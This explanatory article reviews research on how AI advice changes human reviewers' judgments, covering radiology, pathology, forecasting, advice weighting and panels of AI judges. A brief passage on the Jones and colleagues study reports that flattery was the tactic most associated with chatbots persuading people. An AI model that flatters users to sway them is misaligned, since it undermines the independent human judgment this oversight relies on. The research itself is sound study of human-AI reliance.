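# How AI second opinions affect human reviewers' independent judgment

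## What makes a human judgment independent, and how can a second opinion change it?

An AI second opinion is an AI system's assessment of a case that a person is also judging. A doctor gets one when software marks up a scan the doctor has just read. A forecaster gets one by asking a chatbot how likely an event is, and a person paid to grade AI-written answers gets one by asking another model to evaluate them.

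Many institutions use human judgment as a separate check. Hospitals ask two readers to look at the same mammogram, companies pay people to rate the output of their models, and some laws require a person to review automated decisions. Each check depends on the person not simply repeating the mistakes of the machine or the first reader. That may no longer hold once the person has seen the AI's answer, and we can't tell whether it does from their final answer alone.

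### One case, eight outcomes

A radiologist finds a small nodule on a chest scan and records a first judgment, "benign". The software then displays its advice, "malignant". The radiologist looks again and records a final judgment, which may be either. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) had more than 300 medical professionals follow this sequence. Surgery or years of follow-up later show whether each of the three answers was right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes.

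| First judgment | AI's advice | Final judgment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | Correct agreement |
| right | right | wrong | The reviewer drops a right answer that the AI shared |
| right | wrong | right | The reviewer holds out against bad advice |
| right | wrong | wrong | Over-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | The advice corrects the reviewer |
| wrong | right | wrong | Under-reliance |
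| wrong | wrong | right | The reviewer recovers without help from the advice |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | False confirmation, if both gave the same wrong answer |

Over-reliance means abandoning a correct first judgment to follow wrong advice. Under-reliance means keeping a wrong first judgment despite correct advice, and it was the more common error among the doctors Cabitza and colleagues tested. False confirmation occurs when the AI agrees with a person's wrong answer. When a question has only two possible answers, a reviewer and an AI that are both wrong always agree, but when it has more, they can give different wrong answers, and these categories become less precise.

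These definitions require knowing the reviewer's first judgment, and not everyone defines the terms this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. That wider definition includes a radiologist who was already wrong when the software gave the same answer. In that case the software did not replace a right answer with a wrong one, although it may have prevented a second look.

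### Agreeing, being moved, and sharing errors

How often a reviewer agrees with an AI doesn't show how much the AI influenced them. Suppose two radiologists each end up agreeing with the software on 95 scans out of 100. One would have given the same answers without it, while the other changed 20 answers after seeing its output. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore measure reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when their own answer differs from the AI's.

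When the answer is a number, the natural measure of influence is the weight on advice. This is the distance a person moves toward the advice, divided by the distance between their first judgment and the advice. Someone who estimates 100, sees 120 and settles on 108 has a weight of 8/20, or 0.4. Convergence is the movement of final judgments toward the AI's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. A person can converge without ending in agreement with the AI, as in this example.

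Two judges can share errors without seeing each other's answers. An error is the judgment minus the truth, and the error correlation, usually between 0 and 1, measures how much two judges err in the same direction on the same cases. Two judges are independent when their errors are no more alike than chance would make them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three AI models, all now about two years old, for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Different companies had built the models, and none saw another's answers, yet their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Spiro cites a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of any such correlation comes from surprising outcomes, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it too low a probability.

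Keeping people apart does not make their judgments independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same misleading witness, share the same concepts and sit in the same hot room. Such common causes tend to make jurors err together. *Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four notions of independent opinion. Which one applies depends on what evidence people share and how they influence one another.

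When reviewers all consult the same AI system, it becomes another shared influence on their judgments. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) gives some idea of what a shared source does, in an analysis that includes 6,608 people in a large forecasting tournament. Forecasters who had received the same training were wrong together no more often than forecasters with different training. Members of the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams. Team membership may not have been random, so the teams may have attracted like-minded people. Still, a shared AI adviser seems more like the visible team forecasts than the shared training, because it supplies an answer to the particular question.

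### Why moving toward the AI proves little

Moving toward an accurate adviser's opinion is rational. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught medical novices to classify lung nodules as benign or malignant. Unaided, the novices were right on 68% of scans, while the software was right on 83%. If the two err independently and the novice has no other clue, the software is right in about 70% of their disagreements (the odds are 0.83 × 0.32 to 0.17 × 0.68). A novice who always switched to the software's answer would do better than one who never did.

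Human judgments can also converge with an AI's without any influence from it. Spiro looked at 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts shifted toward what AI models would later say, but they also moved toward what actually happened, as crowd forecasts do when news comes in. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining shift toward the AI was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it does not rule out AI influence. It does show that learning from events can easily be mistaken for copying an AI.

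A reviewer needs discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. A novice who always switches to the software's answer will be right exactly as often as the software, and so adds nothing to it. Guo and colleagues distinguish following the AI too often or too seldom overall from following it about the right number of times but on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The participants relied on the AI too much on average, but this did little harm. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would have helped very little.

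Philosophers had reached the same distinction by a different argument. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement gives an outsider no further reason to accept the guru's view, however many followers there are. The same is true of a follower who adopts the guru's opinion only 80% of the time, if they do so equally often when the guru is right and when the guru is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A follower's agreement becomes evidence only when they are more likely to agree with a true opinion than with a false one.

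The novices pass this test. When He and colleagues showed 84 of them the software's output during the task, they disagreed with it on 23% of the scans it got right and 67% of those it got wrong. The software was right on 25 scans and wrong on 5, so the odds that it was right were 5 to 1. When a novice agreed with it, those odds rose to about 11.6 to 1. The novices' accuracy, at 75.5%, was still lower than the software's alone, because the average novice rejected correct advice on nearly six scans and accepted wrong advice on fewer than two. The 67% is an uncertain estimate because it is based on only five scans, but a hospital could measure both disagreement rates for its own reviewers.

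Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that dependent agreement can sometimes add evidence, and that Goldman's formal proof to the contrary rests on an illegitimate assumption. A reviewer who adopted the software only after studying its record gives an outsider some evidence about that record, even if the reviewer approves every output. But that evidence is about the software in general, and it doesn't help catch a mistake in the output under review.

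### What independence is worth

Suppose an AI system and a human reviewer are each wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases, and the reviewer catches most of the AI's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong on 2.8% of cases, and at 0.7 this rises to 7.3%. With a correlation of 0.7, the reviewer approves nearly three quarters of the AI's errors, despite still being wrong on only 10% of cases overall.

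For groups there is a standard formula. The average of n equally accurate judges has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, where v is the variance of one judge's error and r is the error correlation between any two of them. The average of m independent judges would have a variance of v/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five reviewers count as 2.8 independent reviewers when the correlation between them (r) is 0.2, and as 1.3 when r is 0.7. Each added reviewer helps less than the last because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, so even a thousand reviewers count as fewer than 1.5 when r is 0.7.

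Most recent measurements of this kind concern panels of AI judges, which developers use to grade other models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 in a different panel of ten judges, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators on the sentence task are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. That estimate is less certain because it comes from pooled labels and treats the annotators as interchangeable, but it suggests that human panels start with more independence than AI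 panels and so have more of it to lose.

### Better reviewers, worse group

Reviewers can lose their independence even as each of them becomes more accurate. In a hypothetical example, several radiologists each estimate a child's bone age, in months, from an X-ray. Their errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 months, or a variance of 100. An AI system's estimate is equally accurate, and its error is independent of theirs. Every radiologist sees the same AI estimate and moves their own 40% of the way toward it.

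Each final error is now 0.6 times the radiologist's own error plus 0.4 times the AI's. Its variance is 0.36 × 100 + 0.16 × 100 = 52, down from 100. The radiologists are using the advice well, since the best possible weight here, 50%, would only lower the variance to 50. But any two radiologists' errors now share the AI's part, so their covariance is 0.16 × 100 = 16, and their correlation has risen from 0 to 16/52, or 0.31.

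Averaging over n radiologists reduces the error from their own judgments but not the error from the AI. The variance of the group's average is 36/n + 16, compared with 100/n without the AI.

| Radiologists | Variance of the average, no AI | Variance of the average, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 52 |
| 2 | 50 | 34 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 20 | 23.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 19.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 16.7 |

The AI helps groups of up to three radiologists, makes no difference to a group of four, and makes larger groups do worse. If people give the advice a weight of w, the break-even group size is 2/w − 1. Groups of up to eight can therefore benefit when people move only 20% of the way toward the advice, while groups of two or more do worse when people adopt it outright. In a model of hiring and similar screening decisions, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved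 a related result that a shared algorithm can be more accurate for each firm that uses it and still lower the overall quality of the firms' decisions.

The example assumes that somebody pools the answers. If each X-ray gets a single reader, only the fall from 100 to 52 matters, and the AI simply helps. The result also depends on the AI's accuracy. If its standard deviation were 5 months instead of 10, the break-even size would be 16 radiologists. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a shared algorithm can match or outperform separate judges if it combines everything they know. It did so in their simulations, but they doubt that it would be practical to build.

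They also object that human errors are not independent. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to share the same biases, overrating attractive candidates and underrating those with foreign accents. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, three people labelling the same photograph were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, and three forecasters 2.7 times as often. If the errors in the radiologists' first judgments already correlate at 0.25 or more, a group of any size does better with the AI, because its independent error dilutes the mistakes they share. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for forecasters, a range that extends both below and above 0.25.

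The AI helps in this way only if its errors are independent of the human ones, and there is reason to doubt that they are, because AI models learn from what people write. Spiro found that the human crowd's biases by topic closely resembled the models' even before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.87, though across only five topics). If the AI's errors correlate with each radiologist's as much as the radiologists' errors correlate with one another, the AI acts like one more colleague whose opinion everyone has overheard. The errors that everyone shares then remain, and the break-even size is again four, however high the correlation.

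The last assumption is that every reviewer gives the advice the same weight on every case, whether the advice is right or wrong. In the example, a fixed weight can only make reviewers' errors more correlated. Real reviewers can avoid this, as the novices did. He and colleagues used the novices' answers to simulate committees of three that decided by majority vote. Without AI, the committees were right on 70.5% of scans, 5.1 percentage points below what independent errors would have given. With AI during the task, they were right on 82.6%, and the shortfall shrank to 2.3 points. The most likely reason is that the software corrected mistakes the novices would otherwise have shared, while most of them didn't follow it on the scans it got wrong. Novices who had the software only during training, and then worked without it, became a little more accurate than those who never had it, but their committees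 fell 6.4 points short of what independent errors would have given.

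## How far do people move toward advice when they already have an answer?

The radiologists in the bone-age example each moved 40% of the way toward the AI's estimate, which is realistic. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how far people move toward advice, mostly advice from other people, and the average is about 40%. Whether that is too much or too little depends on how accurate the adviser is. The average also combines people who ignore advice with people who adopt it outright.

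### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of these measurements use the same design. A participant, whom psychologists call the judge, estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities. The experimenter then shows the judge an adviser's estimate and asks for a final answer, sometimes offering a bonus for accuracy. The judge usually sees only the adviser's number and never meets the adviser.

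The weight on advice is (final − first) / (advice − first), so a judge who starts at 30, sees 60 and ends at 42 has a weight of 12/30, or 0.4. Researchers usually count a move away from the advice as 0 and a move past it as 1. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and researchers have to leave the case out. The weight on advice therefore can't measure the effect of false confirmation, where an AI repeats the person's own mistake.

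In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved an average of 39% of the way from their first answer toward the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference. With neutral advisers, people moved 35% of the way when the question had one correct answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% when the answer was uncertain or a matter of opinion.

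The true average may be somewhat lower than 0.39, because Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished. They also conclude that people responded to how good the adviser seemed, not to how accurate the advice was. The evidence that people didn't respond to accuracy is thin, because Bailey and colleagues could establish the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of their results and so left it out of the analysis that compared the different influences.

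### Why people hold back

Psychologists call this reluctance to move toward advice egocentric discounting. They have three main explanations, which could all be true at once: people know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's, they overrate their own accuracy, and they start from their first answer and adjust it too little, which is a form of anchoring.

Two studies found that explaining the advice did not detectably increase its influence, which suggests that missing reasons are not the main cause of people's reluctance to move. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then revise their choices after seeing a portfolio from one of two GPT-4 models. Adding a short rationale for the portfolio made no detectable difference to how far they moved. In *ChatGPT's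 advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 participants advice on whether to push a man to his death to save five others. The advice swayed participants just as much without its supporting argument, but they gave no first judgment, so the study can't show how far each person moved.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The conversations were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of the chatbot's answer. Access to the chatbot's reasons may not explain the difference, because flattery was more strongly associated with success than any other tactic the researchers identified in the conversations.

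The evidence for overconfidence is better. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had 403 people choose which estimate would determine their bonus in a guessing task. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose a statistical model's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Both groups were equally confident in the model, but people were more confident in themselves than in a fellow participant. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, similarly conclude that people respond too little to AI predictions, mostly because they overestimate the precision of their own information and less because they doubt the AI.

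Anchoring is harder to isolate. It can't by itself explain why the same number moves people further when they believe it comes from a better source. If anchoring were the only cause, we would also expect everyone to adjust partway toward the advice, but many people don't.

### One average, several kinds of behaviour

In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave 157 British general practitioners (GPs) descriptions of 20 hypothetical patients each. For every patient, the GP estimated how many out of 100 people with the same symptoms and risk factors would have colorectal cancer. The GP then saw the estimate from QCancer, a validated risk calculator, and typed a final estimate. GPs who wanted to keep their first answer had to type it again, so keeping it saved no effort.

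The mean weight on advice was 0.54, but only 12% of final estimates fell about midway between the GP's own estimate and the calculator's (a weight between 0.4 and 0.6). GPs left their estimate unchanged in 29% of cases and replaced it with the calculator's in 27%.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, describe a model that fits this pattern, the dual-hurdle model. It has two stages. A person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only those who compromise go on to the second stage, where they decide how far to move. The mean weight is then

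share who adopt + (share who compromise × their average weight)

On average, the GPs moved 54% of the way toward the advice (0.27 + (0.44 × 0.61) = 0.54), and those who compromised moved about 61% of the way. Choi and colleagues randomly assigned the pension savers to see either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio, and the two groups' final choices differed by 37% of the gap between the portfolios. About a fifth of the savers changed nothing, and the rest moved roughly halfway toward the portfolio they saw.

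The GPs were unusually willing to adopt advice in full. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, applied the dual-hurdle model to more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. Overall, people most often compromised and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full, but the mix varied widely, and in some studies they declined advice more often than they compromised.

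Accuracy and independence both depend on how many people move partway toward the advice and how many adopt or ignore it entirely. In the bone-age example everyone moved 40% of the way, so the variance fell from 100 to 52 and every final judgment contained some of the AI's error. If 40% of the radiologists had adopted the AI's answer and 60% had ignored it, the average weight would have been the same. But the variance would have stayed at 100 unless the radiologists could tell when the AI was closer to the truth, and the AI's error would have carried over in full to 40% of the final judgments and not at all to the rest.

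### When is a weight of 0.4 too little?

Suppose that a person's errors and the AI's both average zero and are independent. With a weight of w on the advice, the final error is (1 − w) times the person's error plus w times the AI's. Its variance is (1 − w)² times the person's error variance plus w² times the AI's, which is smallest when

w = own error variance / (own error variance + AI's error variance)

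*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) derives an equivalent rule from Bayesian updating, treating the first judgment as a prior belief and the advice as a noisy measurement. If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. If the AI's standard deviation is half the person's, its variance is a quarter as large and the best weight is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8.

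The table shows how much accuracy a person loses with a weight of 0.4 when their own errors have a standard deviation of 10 (a variance of 100).

| AI's standard deviation | Best weight | Error variance at the best weight | Error variance at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 52 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 80 | 100 |

A weight of 0.4 on the AI's advice is ideal when the AI's standard deviation is about 1.2 times the person's. If the two are equally accurate, 0.4 is slightly too low but barely increases the error. If the AI is twice as accurate, 0.4 doubles the error variance compared with the best weight, and the person would do better to copy the AI, which gives a variance of 25. If the AI is half as accurate, 0.4 is too high and removes all the benefit of the advice.

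Neutral advisers in these experiments are typically other participants, and moving 37% of the way toward them instead of 50% raises the error variance by only about 7%. Egocentric discounting is therefore a minor fault when the adviser is a peer. The GPs' weight of 0.54 may have been a more serious error, since Pálfi and colleagues think the best weight in their study was close to 1. The patient descriptions contained only factors relevant to the calculator, so the GPs had little to add. With a real patient, a GP can ask questions and notice things that the calculator doesn't use, and the best weight would be lower.

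The formula changes if the person's and the AI's errors are correlated. The best weight on an equally accurate AI is still 0.5, though the advice helps less. The best weight on a more accurate AI rises. It reaches 1 if the standard deviation is 10 for the person's errors and 5 for the AI's, with a correlation of 0.5, because the person's estimate then adds nothing to the AI's. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study what happens when people fail to allow for this correlation, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

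One weight is also unlikely to suit every case. Suppose the AI's standard deviation is always 10, while the person's is 5 on the half of cases where they have useful private information and 20 on the rest. The best weights on the AI's estimate are then 0.2 and 0.8, respectively, which give an average error variance of 50. The best single weight, 0.68, gives 68. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, people adjusted their weights only slightly to how informative their own forecast was compared with the algorithm's. The GPs, who gave a range around each first estimate, did move further toward the calculator's estimate when that range was wide, although their uncertain estimates may also have been the ones furthest from the calculator's.

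A person who gives advice the weight that makes their own answer most accurate loses much of their independence from the adviser. If the person's and the AI's errors are independent at first and the person gives the AI's answer this best weight, w, the correlation between the person's final error and the AI's error is the square root of w. That is 0.71 for an equally accurate AI and 0.89 for an AI whose typical error is half the person's. Moving only 40% of the way toward the more accurate AI's answer would lower the correlation to 0.32 but double the variance of the person's final error. The best weight for individual accuracy is therefore a poor one for a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, and it can also be a poor one for a group that pools its answers.

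### Algorithms and human advisers

Most early studies of advice used human advisers, and many researchers expected people to trust algorithms less. Logg and colleagues tested this by giving everyone the same number, labeled as coming from either people or an algorithm. Both labels were truthful because the number was an average of earlier participants' estimates. In all four comparisons, people gave the number more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

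| Task | Weight with human label | Weight with algorithm label |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Next week's song chart | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How someone would rate a potential date | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The photograph again, with a student sample | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. When 119 researchers who study judgment predicted the result for the dating task, on average they expected people to favour the human advice instead. Himmelstein and Budescu later reanalysed the data with the dual-hurdle model and traced the effect to the first stage. The algorithm label made people more likely to adopt the advice outright, but it didn't make those who compromised move further toward it.

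People can prefer algorithmic advice and still give it too little weight. In a further test with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that an algorithm had produced it from 314 people's estimates. On average, participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. The best weight is 0.5 for one random peer and almost 1 for an average of 314 peers, even if all of them share the same biases, so participants underused the algorithm's advice by more than they underused the person's.

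Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. Both groups estimated the weight of a person in a photograph and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals moved little toward any advice. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from people, but the professionals' were less accurate when it was labelled as an algorithm's, because they made less use of good advice. This is limited evidence about expertise, because there were only three forecasts and the advice on one was badly wrong. In Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis, professionals were also more likely to adopt advice outright when it had the algorithm label.

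The GPs were experts too, and they gave an algorithm more weight than almost any group of judges on record. They had a validated tool for a task they do at work, while the security professionals had an algorithm the experimenters hardly described. Most of the GPs already thought well of cancer-risk calculators, and all had volunteered for a study they knew was about algorithms. Half of them received information about the calculator's accuracy, but it didn't change how far they moved toward its advice.

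No participants in the labelling experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake. In earlier experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people who had seen an algorithm err became less willing to use it, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. This reluctance is what "algorithm aversion" originally meant. It's compatible with algorithm appreciation, because people may start with high trust and lose it when they see errors.

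Jones and colleagues found much the same with chatbots. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an always-correct chatbot 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. This was mainly because they stopped trusting the inaccurate chatbot; trust in the accurate one began high and didn't grow much. Without feedback, they couldn't tell the two apart, and followed the always-correct chatbot 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time. In another of their experiments, chatbots persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The chatbots and humans wrote their own arguments, so this gap isn't purely an effect of the source, unlike the gap in the labelling experiments.

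### Rating advice highly and acting on it

People's opinion of an AI adviser poorly predicts how much it changes their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant and some received no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, differences too small to distinguish from chance.

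This result doesn't show that people resist a chatbot they admire. When the advisers suggested an amount, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' £35.90, so there was little reason for the two groups to diverge. The model had also adapted to the people it was talking to. When the researchers asked it to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. Participants might have moved further if it had recommended that.

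In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then ranked them again. For half of the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their values and circumstances while keeping the same recommendation and evidence. In this group, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others, and participants moved further toward the AI's ranking. Tailoring didn't detectably change ratings of the AI's correctness, intelligence or trustworthiness, but participants did report feeling more influenced. Asking reviewers whether an AI swayed them may therefore reveal more than asking whether they trust it.

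## What happens when doctors record a diagnosis and then see the AI's?

The GPs who moved 54% of the way toward a cancer-risk calculator's estimates rarely changed their referral decisions. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022), the 157 GPs said how inclined they were to refer each patient before and after seeing the calculator's estimate. Their inclination changed 26% of the time, but their decision switched only 3% of the time. A doctor's risk estimate can double from 4% to 8% without changing whether they would refer the patient.

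Most diagnoses are like the referral decision, because a doctor can't move 40% of the way from "benign" to "malignant". So researchers count how often doctors switch diagnoses and check whether they switch in the right cases.

### How often doctors give way

The largest collection of such counts comes from the six experiments that Cabitza and colleagues pooled. Twelve radiologists read 120 knee MRI scans, seven orthopaedic specialists looked for spinal fractures on 12 X-rays, and 21 clinicians classified 20 heart tracings. In the other three experiments, 274 clinicians from across Europe judged sets of 30 endoscopy cases. The researchers simulated the AI and set its accuracy at 78% for the X-rays and 80% for the knee scans and endoscopies. Clinicians rated their confidence from 1 to 6 with both their first and final diagnoses.

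The AI's diagnosis differed from the clinician's first diagnosis in 27% of cases. Clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 28% of those cases and kept their own in the rest. The switching rate was 13% for the knee scans, 44% for the spinal X-rays, and between 26% and 32% in the other four experiments.

Whether 28% is too low depends on whether the clinicians or the AI were right. Cabitza and colleagues measure over-reliance by dividing the number of right answers that clinicians gave up for wrong advice by the number they kept despite it. This ratio is 0.16 in the paper's text and 0.22 in its table (reported as logarithms, −1.83 and −1.50). They measure under-reliance by dividing the number of wrong answers that clinicians kept despite correct advice by the number they corrected. This ratio is 1.8 in the text and 2.0 in the table (reported as 0.56 and 0.70). Both sets of figures imply that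 clinicians followed about a third of the correct advice that contradicted them and about a sixth of the wrong advice. They could tell correct advice from wrong to some extent, but they rejected most of both. Their accuracy rose only slightly, by 2 percentage points according to the abstract and 3.5 according to the results.

Cabitza and colleagues also calculate an "appropriate reliance" score, which is the share of all cases that count as successes. It is also 28%, by coincidence, and they classify it as poor. The score is much stricter than a count of the cases in which clinicians used the advice properly. A case counts as a success if the clinician ends up right after the AI disagrees, or recovers from an error that the AI shared. If the clinician and the AI agree and the answer stays the same, the case counts only if the clinician's confidence rises for a correct answer or falls for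 a wrong one.

The score therefore falls when a radiologist reads a scan correctly, sees the AI agree and feels just as confident as before, even if the radiologist started at 6 out of 6 and could not become more confident. The AI agreed with the clinicians in about 73% of cases, so a clinician who responded perfectly to every disagreement, but whose answers and confidence stayed the same whenever the AI agreed, would score only 27%.

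### The pathologists' seven per cent

Pathologists estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests need a minimum amount of tumour DNA. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make this estimate for 20 images. More than half the experts had over 15 years of experience. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI, a working cell-detection model, was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts judged half the images against a 10-second countdown.

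Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 38 of the 560 readings with AI help, or about 7%, an expert whose own estimate had been correct followed the AI to the wrong side. An expert followed it from the wrong side to the right one in only 29. Even so, the estimates became more accurate on average, with the typical error falling from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

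The 7% is a share of all readings, including those where the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong. The rate of over-reliance must have been higher among readings where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much weight the experts gave the AI's advice, which averaged 0.51 on one measure. In a regression predicting each final estimate, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. There were 19 harmful reversals in each condition, but the final estimates in those cases missed by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Experts with more years in the field changed their estimates less.

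### Some answers change anyway

The two-week gap makes these weights hard to interpret. The experts were making new estimates rather than revising their first ones, and people who judge the same image twice often give two different numbers. The measure that produced 0.51 counts any change as partial reliance on the AI. If an expert first says 30%, the AI says 60% and the expert later says 20%, the expert has moved away from the advice, but the measure still gives a reliance of 10/(40 + 10), or 0.2.

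The regression has a less obvious version of the same problem. Suppose an expert never looks at the AI's estimate, and the errors in their second reading are unrelated to those in their first. The AI's estimate will still help predict the second reading, because both depend on the true value. If the AI is about as accurate as the expert and the images differ widely, the regression will give the AI's estimate and the expert's first reading nearly equal weights, even though the AI had no influence. Real experts probably repeat some of their errors, and the advice probably did sway them, but 0.44 is likely too high. The effect of the countdown is doubtful for the same reason, since hurried first estimates are less reliable and so predict the second ones less well.

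A study of ear disease gives some idea of how much doctors' answers drift over time. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear, nose and throat doctors classified 100 images of eardrums, then classified them again three months later with advice from an AI that was right on 95 of them. Of the 1,300 second diagnoses, 46 were wrong where the first had been right. In 33 of those 46, the AI had given the correct diagnosis, so following its advice can't explain the change. The doctors' first diagnoses had matched the AI's about 800 times, so roughly 4% of those diagnoses drifted from right to wrong. Drift probably explains some of the pathologists' reversals too, particularly for images close to the 25% line.

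Researchers can reduce drift by showing doctors their earlier answers, at the risk of anchoring them. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, did this with ten radiology residents, who sorted mammograms into five standard categories of suspicion. Four weeks later, the residents saw their own answers next to the AI's output and changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. With these changes, they flagged 82% of the breasts that two senior radiologists considered suspicious, up from 72%. Nobody reread the mammograms without AI, so part of the improvement may come from the second look.

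### A trial in which the advice was mostly good

Doctors followed the AI's advice much more readily in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk, and they examined the patient's heart tracing. They then answered four multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after getting advice from GPT-4. For the first two questions, they all read the same prepared response, and for the last two, they questioned the model themselves.

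Half of the physicians saw a white man as the patient and half saw a Black woman. Correct answers rose from 47% to 65% in the group that saw the man and from 63% to 80% in the group that saw the woman. Much of the gain came from the question about what to do first. Only 12% of physicians initially chose the correct answer, a full dose of aspirin and referral to an emergency department. 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have sent the patient home with a low daily dose of aspirin and an appointment a week later.

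The trial shows that physicians will drop a wrong answer for a right one, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would resist wrong advice, because they may have seen hardly any. Goh and colleagues do not report how often the advice was wrong, and the prepared response to the first question appears to have been correct. When the researchers put the same case to ChatGPT again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. If the physicians had read that response, it would have falsely confirmed the mistake most of them had made.

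The results also warrant caution because the trial covered a single patient and had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI. In addition, GPT-4 received a written description of the heart tracing that named the abnormality, which some physicians had missed in the image. Goh and colleagues doubt that this made a difference, because the patient's risk score would have fallen in the same category without the abnormality.

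### Too stubborn or too compliant?

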